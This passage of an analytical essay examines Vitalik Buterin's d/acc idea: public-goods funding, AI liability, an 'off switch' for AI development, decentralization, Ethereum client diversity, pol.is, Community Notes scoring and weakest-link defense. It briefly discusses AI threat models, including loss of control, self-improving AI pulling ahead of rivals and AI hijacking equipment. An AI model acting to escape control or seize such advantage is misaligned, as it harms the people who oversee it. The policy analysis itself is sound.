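Solar power shows one way to speed up a chosen technology. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel falls by about 20 percent each time the total quantity ever shipped doubles. After ten doublings, a panel costs about a ninth as much. Early support can therefore bring a product's price down until ordinary buyers take over. But households want electricity whether or not they worry about the climate, while few people would buy a pocket virus detector in a year with no epidemic.

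Buterin's 2025 reply has two parts. The first is better funding for public goods. He thinks d/acc especially needs this because avoiding central control removes many of the usual ways to make money. Some of Balvi's grantees run successful businesses on open-source work, but Buterin concedes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary.

He also concedes to critics of public funding that governments have used it to justify heavy-handed planning and that it often rewards what sounds good. His favorite method, quadratic funding, tends to become a popularity contest that funds visible applications and gives nothing to the software underneath them. Another method, retroactive funding, pays projects for value they have already provided. In the version run by Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, a small group of selected voters decides who gets paid, so personal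 connections can count for too much.

In deep funding, Buterin's latest proposal, jurors compare projects instead of valuing each one separately. He cites a study in which people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, and infers that people are bad at valuing something in isolation. A juror might judge whether a fan design or a particle sensor contributed more to an open-source air filter, and by how much. The answers build up a map of which projects depend on which others. Each juror answers a small random sample of questions, and anyone can submit an AI model to answer the rest. The combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers then determines how the money is divided.

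This is an ingenious way to allocate money, but it doesn't raise any. Balvi had a windfall to give away, and a program meant to protect everyone can't count on another one.

The second part of the reply, legal liability, comes closer to what Nielsen wanted because it changes what is profitable. If companies had to pay for the damage their AI systems cause, safer designs and better protection would be worth buying. Buterin would start by holding users liable, since they decide what the AI does. Many users could never pay for a disaster, so he would also consider liability for companies that build AI models or offer them as a service, and even for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. Liability would discourage risky products and reward protective ones, which are the two halves of the differential idea. But it wouldn't apply to militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of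 an AI catastrophe.

### Applying the principle to AI

The most direct application is to develop methods for making AI safe before making AI much more powerful. Sandberg recommends this and says that researchers in AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that are good for people, already think in these terms. In the 2022 paper's terms, alignment is a safety technology because it changes the AI itself. The recommendation doesn't require decentralization, since a single company could do all the alignment work in secret.

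*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to access. It sets out options for giving cyber defenders AI capabilities, ranging from promoting access to denying it by default. The plan assumes that someone can refuse access. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) covers AI models that anyone can download, where nobody can refuse access after release. It recommends public incentives for specialized datasets and more cooperation, so that defenders can build AI tools to detect attacks and find weaknesses before attackers do. Many independent groups could share such datasets, which suits d/acc better than controlling access. The paper also warns that attackers can design malware to fool the detectors and that false alarms can overwhelm responders.

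Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, take the other half of the principle much further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they are pessimistic about Buterin's proposal because some weapons, such as biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. In the invented example, the defense might arrive on time and still only cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of catastrophe over fifty years would then be about 40 percent, far more than the risk the gap added.

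Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI development everywhere, and they expect the world will need to use it. This is differential development with almost no acceleration and a lot of central coordination. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under this plan, and the risk of permanent tyranny as medium, the same as under the present arrangement of lightly regulated companies. These ratings are their own judgments, and the tyranny rating is the hardest to accept, because a body able to stop AI development everywhere would have a power that no institution has now.

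They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, which is the problem Bostrom started from in 2002. AI currently meets one of Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialized chips in large, visible facilities. Buterin has proposed a switch for a temporary halt, but he doesn't expect this condition to last. He thinks that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later, so the value of a pause depends on the defenses people build during it.

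## Decentralized: protection that does not depend on a central power

Whoever held the off switch that Barnett and Scher want would decide when AI development stopped and when it could resume. Other safety plans give a similar power to a licensing agency, an international consortium or a country considered responsible. d/acc is unusual because it tries to protect people without creating such an authority. Without decentralization, it would add little to what effective altruists and Clifford already recommend.

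Buterin supports this reading when he writes for the crypto community. In 2025 he described d/acc as extending crypto's values, including decentralization and censorship resistance, to other areas of technology. People in cryptocurrency often put "decentralized" first, and the summary above ChainCatcher's translation of Buterin's essay calls the idea simply "decentralized acceleration". Enthusiasts for "decentralized AI", meaning AI that no single company controls, often do the same, although Buterin thinks many of them pay too little attention to defense.

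### The center as a source of danger

The case for decentralization is that a central power strong enough to protect people may also threaten them. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Buterin credits such refusals with preventing nuclear war and letting the Berlin Wall open, and he fears that AI will remove this check. In 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he thought similar tools might let a political elite of 500 control a whole country. With surveillance, a government can allow a protest and quietly go after the participants later. If it also replaces its soldiers with robots that cannot refuse orders, the regime might last forever.

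Nielsen raised a puzzle that counts against this. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the East German secret police knew about East Germans, yet they behave much better. The usual explanations are that companies can't imprison anyone and that customers can leave. Neither fully satisfied Nielsen, who noted that leaving all three companies is very hard. The puzzle suggests that the danger of a central power depends on what restrains it as well as on how much it knows.

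### Three examples from Covid

Buterin's evidence that centers cause harm comes from the pandemic, and his three examples are not equally strong.

The first is that research funded by major governments may have started it. The American National Institutes of Health paid for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through a nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance. The agency says those viruses were too different genetically to have become the one that causes Covid. In January 2025 the CIA leaned toward a laboratory origin, but with low confidence. That June, the World Health Organization's advisory group on origins found that most of the available evidence favored a spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the information it needed. The example remains disputed. Even if a laboratory was responsible, spreading the same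 research among more laboratories would increase the risk, because one accident is enough to start a pandemic.

The second example is well supported. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that Covid was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal for the WHO to take airborne spread seriously, and the WHO acknowledged that the evidence for it was growing. It did not plainly describe the disease as airborne on its public pages until late 2021. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that it should have acted much earlier.

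Buterin does not compare the World Health Organization's response with Japan's. By March 2020 the Japanese government was warning people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, advice that makes most sense if a virus lingers in indoor air. That government is also a central authority, but it is one of about two hundred national governments, and it could act on its own experts' judgment while the organization hesitated. The episode supports having several authorities, which is a weaker claim than that there should be none.

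The third example is the backlash against compulsory distancing and vaccination. KFF, an American health policy organization, found in December 2022 that 44 percent of Republicans and people who leaned Republican thought parents should be free to refuse the measles vaccine for schoolchildren, up from 20 percent in 2019. Mandates may have contributed to this shift, but Covid vaccination had become a partisan issue before most of them began. Mandates also had benefits. In a study of six countries that required Covid certificates, Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer found that vaccination rose in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, but not in Germany or Denmark. Buterin's prediction that the backlash may last for decades is too recent to test.

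### Nine polls

In November 2023 Buterin asked followers on three online platforms whether they would rather have one body get very advanced AI ten years before anyone else or have everyone wait ten years for it. On each platform he ran separate polls with a company, a government and a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. He admitted that each poll was small but thought the consistent results made up for it.

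Consistent results across the nine polls can't correct a bias they all share. Nielsen pointed to "a big selection effect", since Buterin's followers tend to be people looking for alternatives to government-run money, who could be expected to dislike central control. The polls also offered no middle option, such as several companies under one regulator.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of the general public is better evidence of distrust. It found that only 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 73 percent in 1958. Big Think, an online magazine, cites the survey and presents d/acc as suited to an age of low trust. But people who distrust their government may still want it to run the army and approve vaccines.

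Buterin's followers said in his polls that they would give up ten years of progress to keep AI decentralized, an odd result for an accelerationist. From this he argued that licensing schemes meet resistance because they leave a powerful technology to a few developers. He wondered whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and a rule that any permitted models be open source.

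### What a decentralized defense needs

Buterin imagines a vaccine that nobody could withhold, because any modern medical facility could make it from published instructions with equipment it already has. People could take it as a nasal spray, without waiting for a nurse. Other laboratories could check that a dose contains what the instructions specify, so patients wouldn't have to trust the manufacturer. The vaccine would be available worldwide within a month of the first detection of an outbreak.

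Publishing the instructions for a technology doesn't give most people practical control over it. Nielsen noted that he could in principle change his open-source web browser, but in practice he is stuck with what he is given. Few people have the skill to modify such software, and fewer have the time and money. He expected technology to keep shifting control toward the people who make the tools, however benevolent they are. Advanced AI might give users back some control by rewriting software on request, but he doubted it would give back much, because describing exactly what you want is itself a difficult skill. Similarly, a hundred local factories that can each make the vaccine are much harder to control than one, but most patients still can't make it themselves.

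Some defenses require knowing who people are, which normally takes a central body that checks everyone's identity. A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a color-blind friend, and you want to prove that their colors differ. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either switches them or doesn't, shows them again and asks you whether they switched them. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colors differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

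Computers do the same thing with mathematics, and can put the whole argument into one short message that anyone can check. Buterin gives the example of a modern passport, whose chip contains the holder's details and a digital signature from the government. Anyone can verify the signature with a key that the government publishes, but ordinarily they have to see the details to do so. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder's phone proves only that it has details with a valid signature from, say, Brazil. To stop someone from voting twice in an online poll, the phone also sends a number computed from the passport and the name of the poll. The same passport always gives the same number in that poll, and other people can't work backward from the number to the passport.

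Buterin cites an early application called Zupass. Hundreds of people used it at Zuzalu, a residential gathering in Montenegro in 2023, and thousands later used it for tickets at an Ethereum conference. Zuzalu residents could use it to vote anonymously while proving that they were residents.

A passport proof reduces how much people must trust a central issuer, because no company has to collect everyone's documents. The government still decides who gets a passport, though, and could issue false ones. If it kept a copy of each signed record, it might also be able to calculate the voters' numbers and identify them, unless the designers mixed in a secret that only the holder knows.

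### Ethereum's experience

Buterin concedes that decentralization doesn't maintain itself, citing Ethereum, the network he helped create. Validators, who lock up some of its currency as a deposit, vote on which transactions the network accepts. They use software called a client, and several independent teams write competing clients so that a mistake in one won't bring down the network. If a client with more than a third of the votes has a serious bug, the network may be unable to finalize transactions. If the client has more than two thirds, the network may finalize the wrong record.

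One client, Prysm, was above that higher limit for a while. In January 2022 it appeared to have 68.1 percent of validators, according to *Part 2* of Edgington's guide to Ethereum's design (2026). Edgington recalls a test network on which a fault in the majority client caused chaos and many validators lost part of their deposits. By late 2023, according to Buterin, Prysm's share had fallen from above 70 percent to under 45. He attributed this to deliberate coordinated effort, and compared Ethereum to the libertarian dream of a market in which social pressure replaces antitrust law.

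Prysm's share has fallen further since the effort broke up its majority, but another client, Lighthouse, has grown to roughly half the network by two counts. *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, put Lighthouse at 43 percent and Prysm at 31 percent in October 2025. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* showed Lighthouse on 55 percent of the computers it counted in June 2026, and Prysm on 21 percent. The network's other layer of software, which processes the transactions, depends less on one client. Geth, which used to dominate that layer, ran on about 40 percent of the computers.

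These shares are estimates, because nobody can see for certain which client a validator runs. *Data Methodology*, a page on a website that tracks the problem, says one common method counts computers, so a machine that serves thousands of validators counts the same as a hobbyist's. Adrian's *Ethereum Client-Diversität* compares three measures that the site displayed on September 16, 2026. One put Lighthouse at 51 percent, another put a third client, Teku, at 54 percent, and a defunct tool put Teku at 99.8 percent. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* tracked the validators whose turn it was to propose new blocks. During 2025, the share of turns that went to validators using only Lighthouse rose from 26 to 39 percent, and the share for those using only Prysm fell from 28 to about 15 percent. The sample covers only validators who use Flashbots' service, but it supports the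 evidence that Lighthouse is growing.

The uncertainty may get worse. Adrian describes a proposal to give validators new keys every day, which would protect their privacy by making their activity harder to link over time, but would also make it harder to tell whether a few operators were taking over. Buterin wants both privacy and dispersed power, and here each makes the other harder to achieve.

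### Many competing AIs

Some people who fear an AI monopoly want many companies to build powerful AIs that keep each other in check. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and expects it to be unstable, partly because of Ethereum's experience and partly because many ordinary markets turn into monopolies. Superintelligent AIs might be even less stable, because one that could improve itself might pull ahead very quickly. People can persuade Ethereum validators to switch client software, but they could not restore the balance among AIs more powerful than humans. Nielsen, who disagreed with Buterin on much else, also thought such instability likely, since information businesses so often end with one winner.

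Buterin thinks that even with a stable balance of power among many superintelligent AIs, humans would be little more than pets. He would rather build AI that extends human thinking, starting with tools people use directly and moving toward brain-computer interfaces. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work, because the interfaces would read from and write to people's minds.

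### Making technology spread

In December 2025, Buterin returned to the problem in *Balance of power*, arguing that people both need and fear large governments, large businesses and mass movements (Buterin, 2025). A group with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so next year it might have 2.02 times as much. At that rate, the ratio would double in about seventy years. Such leads used to be limited because large organizations were clumsy and their ideas leaked to competitors. Automation now makes large organizations easier to manage, and companies sell products that customers can use but can't inspect or alter.

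Vitalik Buterin's remedy for concentrated power is to force technology to spread. He praises the European Union for requiring a common charging port, and open-source licenses that oblige anyone building on the software to share their work on the same terms. He suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology. He also supports making products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission, as makers of cheap printer ink do.

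Some of these measures need a government strong enough to overrule large companies, so Buterin would use one center of power to restrain another. This works only while the two remain opponents, and he complains that technology leaders and the US government have been merging when they should be checking each other.

Buterin also wants every project to plan how it will avoid becoming a center of power, just as it plans how to make money. His example is Lido, a service that pools people's deposits and holds about 24 percent of all the ether locked up by validators. He worries less about Lido than he would about a single company of that size, because dozens of operators run it and depositors can veto its decisions. He still doesn't think it should control all the deposits.

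Spreading technology also increases the number of people who could use it to cause a catastrophe. Buterin presents d/acc as the answer to that danger, provided that everyone has access to defenses that keep pace with new means of attack. The 2023 essay put defense first, but in *Balance of power* the goal is to disperse power, and defensive technology makes doing so safe enough to attempt.

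## Democratic: three meanings of one word

Spreading power among many people doesn't determine how they should decide questions that affect them all. "Democratic" is the only word in the 2025 formula that could cover this, but writers on d/acc use it in three senses, and only one is about making decisions together.

### Free government, shared decisions and wide access

The most common meaning of "democratic" is free government. The 2023 essay has a section headed "Defense-favoring worlds help healthy and democratic governance thrive", where Buterin treats democracy as more likely when defense is easy. In this sense, engineers could supply the defenses without a public vote. He mostly uses the same meaning in the 2025 essay, where he lists "decentralized, democratic or liberal" political structures as the ones that suffer when defense is hard.

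In 2023, Buterin used "democracy acceleration" in a different sense, for tools such as pol.is that help a community make a decision. He suggested that they could "democratize the governance" of institutions working on AI. His complaint about the OpenAI board also fits this meaning, since he objected to how five people had made a choice. In 2025 he relabeled these tools "progressive" social technology to distinguish them from defensive tools, and admitted that they had felt disconnected from the rest of his argument. He then tried to connect them by noting that the same ideas work in hostile settings, where people need protection from liars, and in friendly ones, where they only need to find out what they agree on.

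The remaining sense is wide access, as when people say that cheap cameras democratized filmmaking. Buterin seldom uses the word "democratic" for this, but the idea appears in both essays. In 2023 he favored making permitted AI models open source partly for "equality of access". In 2025 he borrowed the phrase "access to tools" from Stewart Brand, publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and said that people need knowledge and resources as well as freedom from interference.

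A published vaccine recipe can be democratic in one of these senses but not the other two. Anyone with a laboratory can use it, even if a private fund chose the project without consulting anyone and the laboratory is in a dictatorship.

Switzerland is an example of two of these meanings. According to Buterin, its mountains helped free government survive. Munro and Wang (2024), in *d/acc social tech from a swiss perspective*, a talk at Devcon's d/acc day, focused more on how the Swiss make decisions. They proposed building on 700 years of Swiss self-government and spreading its methods to other countries.

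### Why democratic and decentralized differ

Voters can choose to centralize power. In November 1852 French voters approved the return of the empire, by an official count of nearly 8 million to about 250,000. The government had silenced much of the opposition, so the margin is weak evidence of public support, but a free majority could make the same choice. Voters may also centralize power for sensible reasons, for instance by having one national agency buy air filters for every school.

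A system can also be decentralized without being democratic. Nobody controls email as a whole, but its users have never voted on how it works. Ethereum is a more awkward example for Buterin, because a fairly small group of developers makes most decisions about changes to the network in regular calls. He thinks this works well enough for technical questions that most people don't feel strongly about, but not for questions about the network's economics or basic values.

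In 2016, an attacker drained money from an investment fund built on Ethereum, and the community had to decide whether to rewrite the blockchain's record to return it. A website called Carbonvote polled people but weighted their votes by how much ether they held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. The developers went ahead with the change. Those who objected kept running the unaltered version, which survives as a separate network called Ethereum Classic.

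Decentralization let the objectors leave, but it did not give them the equal vote they would have had in a democracy. Being able to leave protects people, and for a piece of software that may be enough. It helps much less for someone who objects to the air in the only school in town.

### The case for deciding together

The fullest argument for the collective sense comes from outside d/acc, in *Plurality*, by the political economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The book describes technology that helps people cooperate across their social differences. Buterin (2024) reviewed it at length and with considerable sympathy in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*.

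Weyl contrasts his program with two rivals. Under what he calls technocracy, a small elite with powerful AI produces abundance and hands out shares, and nobody else's opinion matters much. Under libertarianism, property rights and contracts are supreme, and a person's main protection is the right to leave. Weyl thinks technocracy risks authoritarian rule and libertarianism risks conflict because people fail to coordinate. He thinks existing democracies risk stagnation, which would let the other two outcompete them. He therefore wants a faster and more detailed democracy that uses digital tools to gather the views of very large groups.

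Buterin supports the argument with his own example, cooling the planet by spraying particles into the air, which would affect everyone whether or not they agreed to it. If the technique ever works, he finds it hard to imagine any outcome today except a few powerful countries deciding for everyone, and he thinks Plurality's ideas may be the best chance of something better. Spreading the equipment among more countries wouldn't help, since a hundred countries each setting the temperature would be worse than one.

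He also thinks that shared decisions could keep small technological leads from growing into dominance, a problem he returns to in *Balance of power*. Plurality proposes to address this by funding shared projects democratically and limiting ownership, so that whoever builds something very powerful owns only part of it.

More voting isn't automatically better. The votes of 10,000 people who decide independently mostly cancel out, so a bloc of 100 people who always vote together can have as much influence as all of them. Weyl and Tang therefore propose counting a bloc of 10,000 like-minded voters as 100 votes, the square root of its size.

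Blocs are hard to identify because their members have an incentive to hide their membership. Buterin suggests detecting blocs from the votes themselves. Each pair of voters shares one vote, which is split among the issues on which the two agree. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything and all vote yes on one proposal. David and Eve vote no, and this is the only issue on which they agree. In an ordinary count, yes wins 3–2. Under the pairwise rule, the yes side's three pairs contribute a total of only 11/12 of a vote to this issue, because they spread their votes over many others. David and Eve contribute a whole vote, so the no side wins.

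This would make it harder for someone to win by creating a hundred fake accounts. But it would also penalize people who agree for good reasons, such as reading the same sound evidence. If Alice persuaded Bob, for example, she might reasonably object that her vote counted for less as a result.

Buterin also faults Weyl and Tang for not distinguishing better ideas from worse ones, and he would add prediction markets, where people who are wrong lose money. He finds their goals too modest, since they hope to extend life by two decades and he wants a future ten thousand times better than the present. Still, he shares their interest in how people talk before they vote. He estimates that the success of a group's governance depends about 20 percent on its formal rules and 80 percent on how its members communicate beforehand.

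### How Pol.is finds agreement

In a pol.is conversation, anyone can submit a short statement about the issue, and everyone else can agree, disagree or pass. People can't reply to one another, which removes most of the opportunities to quarrel. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then groups people whose rows are similar, without anyone defining the groups in advance.

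Suppose 100 people are discussing a ride-hailing app, and the software finds 70 who mostly side with the app's passengers and 30 who mostly side with taxi drivers. The statement that the app's drivers should not need a license has 63 supporters in the passengers' group and 3 in the taxi drivers' group. The statement that every driver must carry insurance for passengers has 42 supporters in the first group and 24 in the second. Both statements have 66 supporters in total, so an ordinary poll would rank them equally.

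One of pol.is's scores multiplies each group's rate of agreement with a statement. The license statement gets 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the insurance statement gets 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. A statement that any group rejects scores close to zero, however large the other groups are. The insurance statement therefore ranks first, and the participants can see that they already have the start of a rule.

Taiwan used pol.is in public deliberations on proposed laws, including the rules for services like Uber. The process showed what people could accept but did not let them decide, because the results were advisory and officials still had to write the regulations. The results also depend on who takes part and who frames the question.

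### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes applies a similar idea on X, formerly Twitter, which is a much less friendly place. Contributors can write a note correcting or adding context to a post, and other contributors rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if it scores well enough. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, a developer recalls wanting notes that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree".

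The program turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict every rating with one equation:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean is the same for everyone. Leniency is how generous a rater is in general. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and the program multiplies the rater's by the note's, so the prediction rises when the two have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. The program is given only the ratings, and it adjusts all the other values until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. In the United States, the resulting viewpoints correspond roughly to left and right.

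In this invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.4, all raters have zero leniency, and every rater rates each note helpful or not helpful.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 | +0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 56 | 20 | 76 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
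| C | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.10 |

Note A is the most popular. For the large group the equation gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1, and for the small group 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0, which matches how they voted. A's support is almost entirely due to viewpoint, so it has the same helpfulness as note C, which only half of each group liked. Note B has fewer supporters than A, but most of each group supports it. In the basic version of the program a note needs a helpfulness of about 0.40, so X would show only B.

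The real scores would be lower, because the program penalizes large values. It penalizes helpfulness more heavily than viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's support, it favors viewpoint as the explanation. Weyl and Tang point out that the program puts all opinions on a single line. They would like platforms to map many communities and use the same method to choose which posts people see.

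### What Community Notes achieves

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes significantly reduced the views, reposts, likes and replies that posts received. It estimated how each post would have fared without its note using synthetic control, a method that combines comparable posts into a stand-in for the noted one. Notes made the most difference when X attached them soon after the post appeared, or when the post was already attracting a lot of attention.

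Notes usually arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the median helpful note gained that status 6.2 hours after it was written. The median post that received a helpful note had been up for 15.3 hours by then. The average was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days. Notes written later were also less likely to succeed. Delays were no shorter for health posts. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note, and the rating took another 7.2 hours. These figures describe only notes that received a verdict, so they leave out most of the misleading posts that someone tried to correct.

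X displays few of the Community Notes its users write. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X displayed 43,782 of the 437,396 notes in a dataset running from November 2022 to July 2024, or 10 percent. It later withdrew 30 percent of those as more ratings came in, so only about 7 percent of all the notes stayed up. Some of the withdrawals may have corrected hasty decisions, but readers had already seen the notes.

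A system that depends on a crowd gives little protection to speakers of languages with few contributors. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that about 11 percent of notes were rated helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but under 6 percent were in Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes.

The low share isn't entirely a failure, since the equation exists to hold back notes that please only one side, and some notes are bad. But many good ones probably never get enough ratings. In the health study, 87.9 percent of notes never got beyond "Needs More Ratings" status. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful has also been broadly falling since May 2024, and warns that contributors may give up if nobody sees most of what they write.

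AI may relieve the shortage of note writers. AI systems now write some notes, and contributors' feedback can lead to revised versions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) evaluates these notes by the same two measures as other notes, the helpfulness term in the equation and the time they take to reach a verdict. But faster writing won't help much if human raters remain scarce.

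Buterin admires Community Notes, and it deserves much of the praise as a way of protecting people from falsehoods without appointing a censor. But its decisions are only partly collective, because contributors choose the notes while X chooses the scoring equation, the threshold and who may contribute. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results, but they can't overrule the company if it changes the rules.

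### Who makes the tools

That is close to Nielsen's objection that toolmakers keep control even when they publish their code. He grouped d/acc with effective altruism and e/acc as versions of "technocratic capitalism", though he thought Buterin much less inclined than the others to redesign society from above. Under all three, he wrote, people may benefit enormously from technology and still find it is something done to them. One of his main criticisms was that d/acc doesn't address the growing division between people who have a say over technology and those who don't.

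The objection applies most strongly to democracy understood as wide access, since access to a tool means little to someone who can't use it. It applies less to democracy as collective decision-making, because a person who can't write software can still vote on what software companies may do. There is also a partial answer in Taiwan, where volunteer programmers built improved copies of government websites and ministries adopted the popular ones. The programmers were still a skilled minority, but the public could use both versions and show which it preferred.

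Nielsen also counted voting, civil rights and suffrage among the biggest advances in human civilization, and noted that they were social ideas rather than technologies. If he is right, advocates of "democracy acceleration" may need to spend less time on software and more on persuading governments to be bound by what the public decides.

David Z. Morris raised a different doubt in Unchained. He thought Buterin emphasized decentralization and democratic decision-making most, but found it easy to see d/acc as a "rebranding" of the left-wing libertarianism common in the Ethereum community. He meant this fairly kindly, and credited Buterin with spending close to a decade reducing his own power over the network. In his account, decentralization lets democracy flourish "at the local or small-group level".

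Morris's label, left-wing libertarian, fits Buterin better than he might like. A left-wing libertarian wants small groups to run their own affairs, which is a weaker demand than asking whole nations to vote on the direction of AI. In 2023 Buterin told followers of Weyl that d/acc "can easily include" their emphasis on better democratic coordination, which suggests that d/acc doesn't require it. Weyl goes further in RadicalxChange's *Why I Am a Pluralist*, where he calls it crucial that groups be accountable to the individuals who make them up. He contrasts this with fascism, which also had plenty of groups but ran them from the top. Morris's label doesn't reflect Buterin's stated willingness to accept government intervention now to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

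### Should democracies lead in AI?

A rival use of "democratic" is about which countries should hold the most powerful technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described this view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself, and he feared that it would improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats depend on. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by developing it quickly, protecting its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from rivals. The coalition would use AI to secure military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy.

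Amodei shares Buterin's fear of permanent tyranny, but his argument is a serious objection to d/acc. If an autocracy reaches very powerful AI first, defensive technologies such as air filters and secure phones may not keep its neighbors free. Someone who values democracy in the sense of free government might accept concentrated power in friendly hands to avoid that outcome.

Buterin raised his doubts about this kind of plan in replies to other people. In 2023, after objecting to e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, he asked whether its supporters had to be "America maximalists". In 2025 he answered Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its computing. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. He also disliked the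 assumption behind chip export controls that "our side" is trustworthy and the other side isn't.

Such a coalition would also be democratic only in a limited sense, because its members would answer to their own voters and most of the world's people would have no vote in any of them. Buterin had already complained in his review of *Plurality* that democracy within nation-states ignores people outside them, even though two thirds of global inequality is between countries. If limits on AI are necessary, he would rather impose them on everyone equally and do the hard work of getting governments to cooperate. Those governments would have to include China's, which is not a democracy in any sense that d/acc uses.

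## Does defense need a central provider?

Amodei and Buterin disagree about whom to trust with power, but also about the factual question of whether some kinds of protection can come only from one strong provider. If they can, people who want to be safe will sometimes have to accept a powerful protector. If protection comes mostly from many small efforts combined, the defensive and decentralized readings of the "d" will seldom conflict.

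### Weakest links, sums and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how people's efforts combine. Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and explained it with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, their efforts add up. If the enemy can climb over the lowest part, only the worst stretch counts, and it is a weakest-link case. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot case.

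Computer networks are often weakest-link systems. Suppose 1,000 sites share a network, each has a 99 percent chance of keeping intruders out, and an intruder who enters one can reach them all. The chance that every site holds would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, compared with about 90 percent for ten sites. Varian finds more generally that adding participants makes a system less reliable when it depends on the weakest link, but more reliable when it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

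This looks bad for d/acc, whose supporters want many independent participants. But even a very good manager in charge of all 1,000 sites would struggle. To have a 90 percent chance that every site holds, the manager would have to cut each site's chance of failure from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500.

It is usually easier to stop one failure from spreading. Hirshleifer's example was an imaginary island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch lets the water in on everyone. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a nervous islander can wall in their own land. In his version, two neighbors split a square island. Protecting it together takes four lengths of wall. Protecting each half separately takes five, because one neighbor adds a length down the middle. With that extra length, the nervous neighbor no longer depends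 on the careless one. Network engineers do much the same when they divide a network into sealed parts. If an intruder at one of the 1,000 sites can't reach the others, about ten sites will fail on average and the rest will be fine.

Some links are unavoidably shared, and for these Varian's analysis points toward a common rule. He finds that making one party pay for every failure doesn't work in a weakest-link system, presumably because a party who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Instead, a court has to set a level of care and charge whoever fell below it. By the same reasoning, if owners were liable when an AI hijacks their equipment, as Buterin suggests, they would still defend it themselves, but a court or legislature would have to tell them how much defense is enough.

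The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that protecting the earth from an asteroid is a best-shot case, because one successful interception saves everyone. Spreading a fixed budget thinly is a mistake here. Twenty small programs, each with a 3 percent chance of success, have about a 46 percent chance between them, far worse than a single program with a 90 percent chance. But a second program as good as the first would raise the chance to 99 percent, and the world would no longer depend on the goodwill of one space agency. So a best-shot defense needs at least one very strong provider but is safer with two.

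Best-shot defenses are hard to fund because everyone is tempted to rely on whoever goes first. Hirshleifer thought this free riding would be worse in best-shot cases than in others. In experiments he ran with Glenn Harrison, people contributed more than simple theory predicted, but results from laboratory games may not apply to something as large as a space program.

### An outbreak that nobody commands

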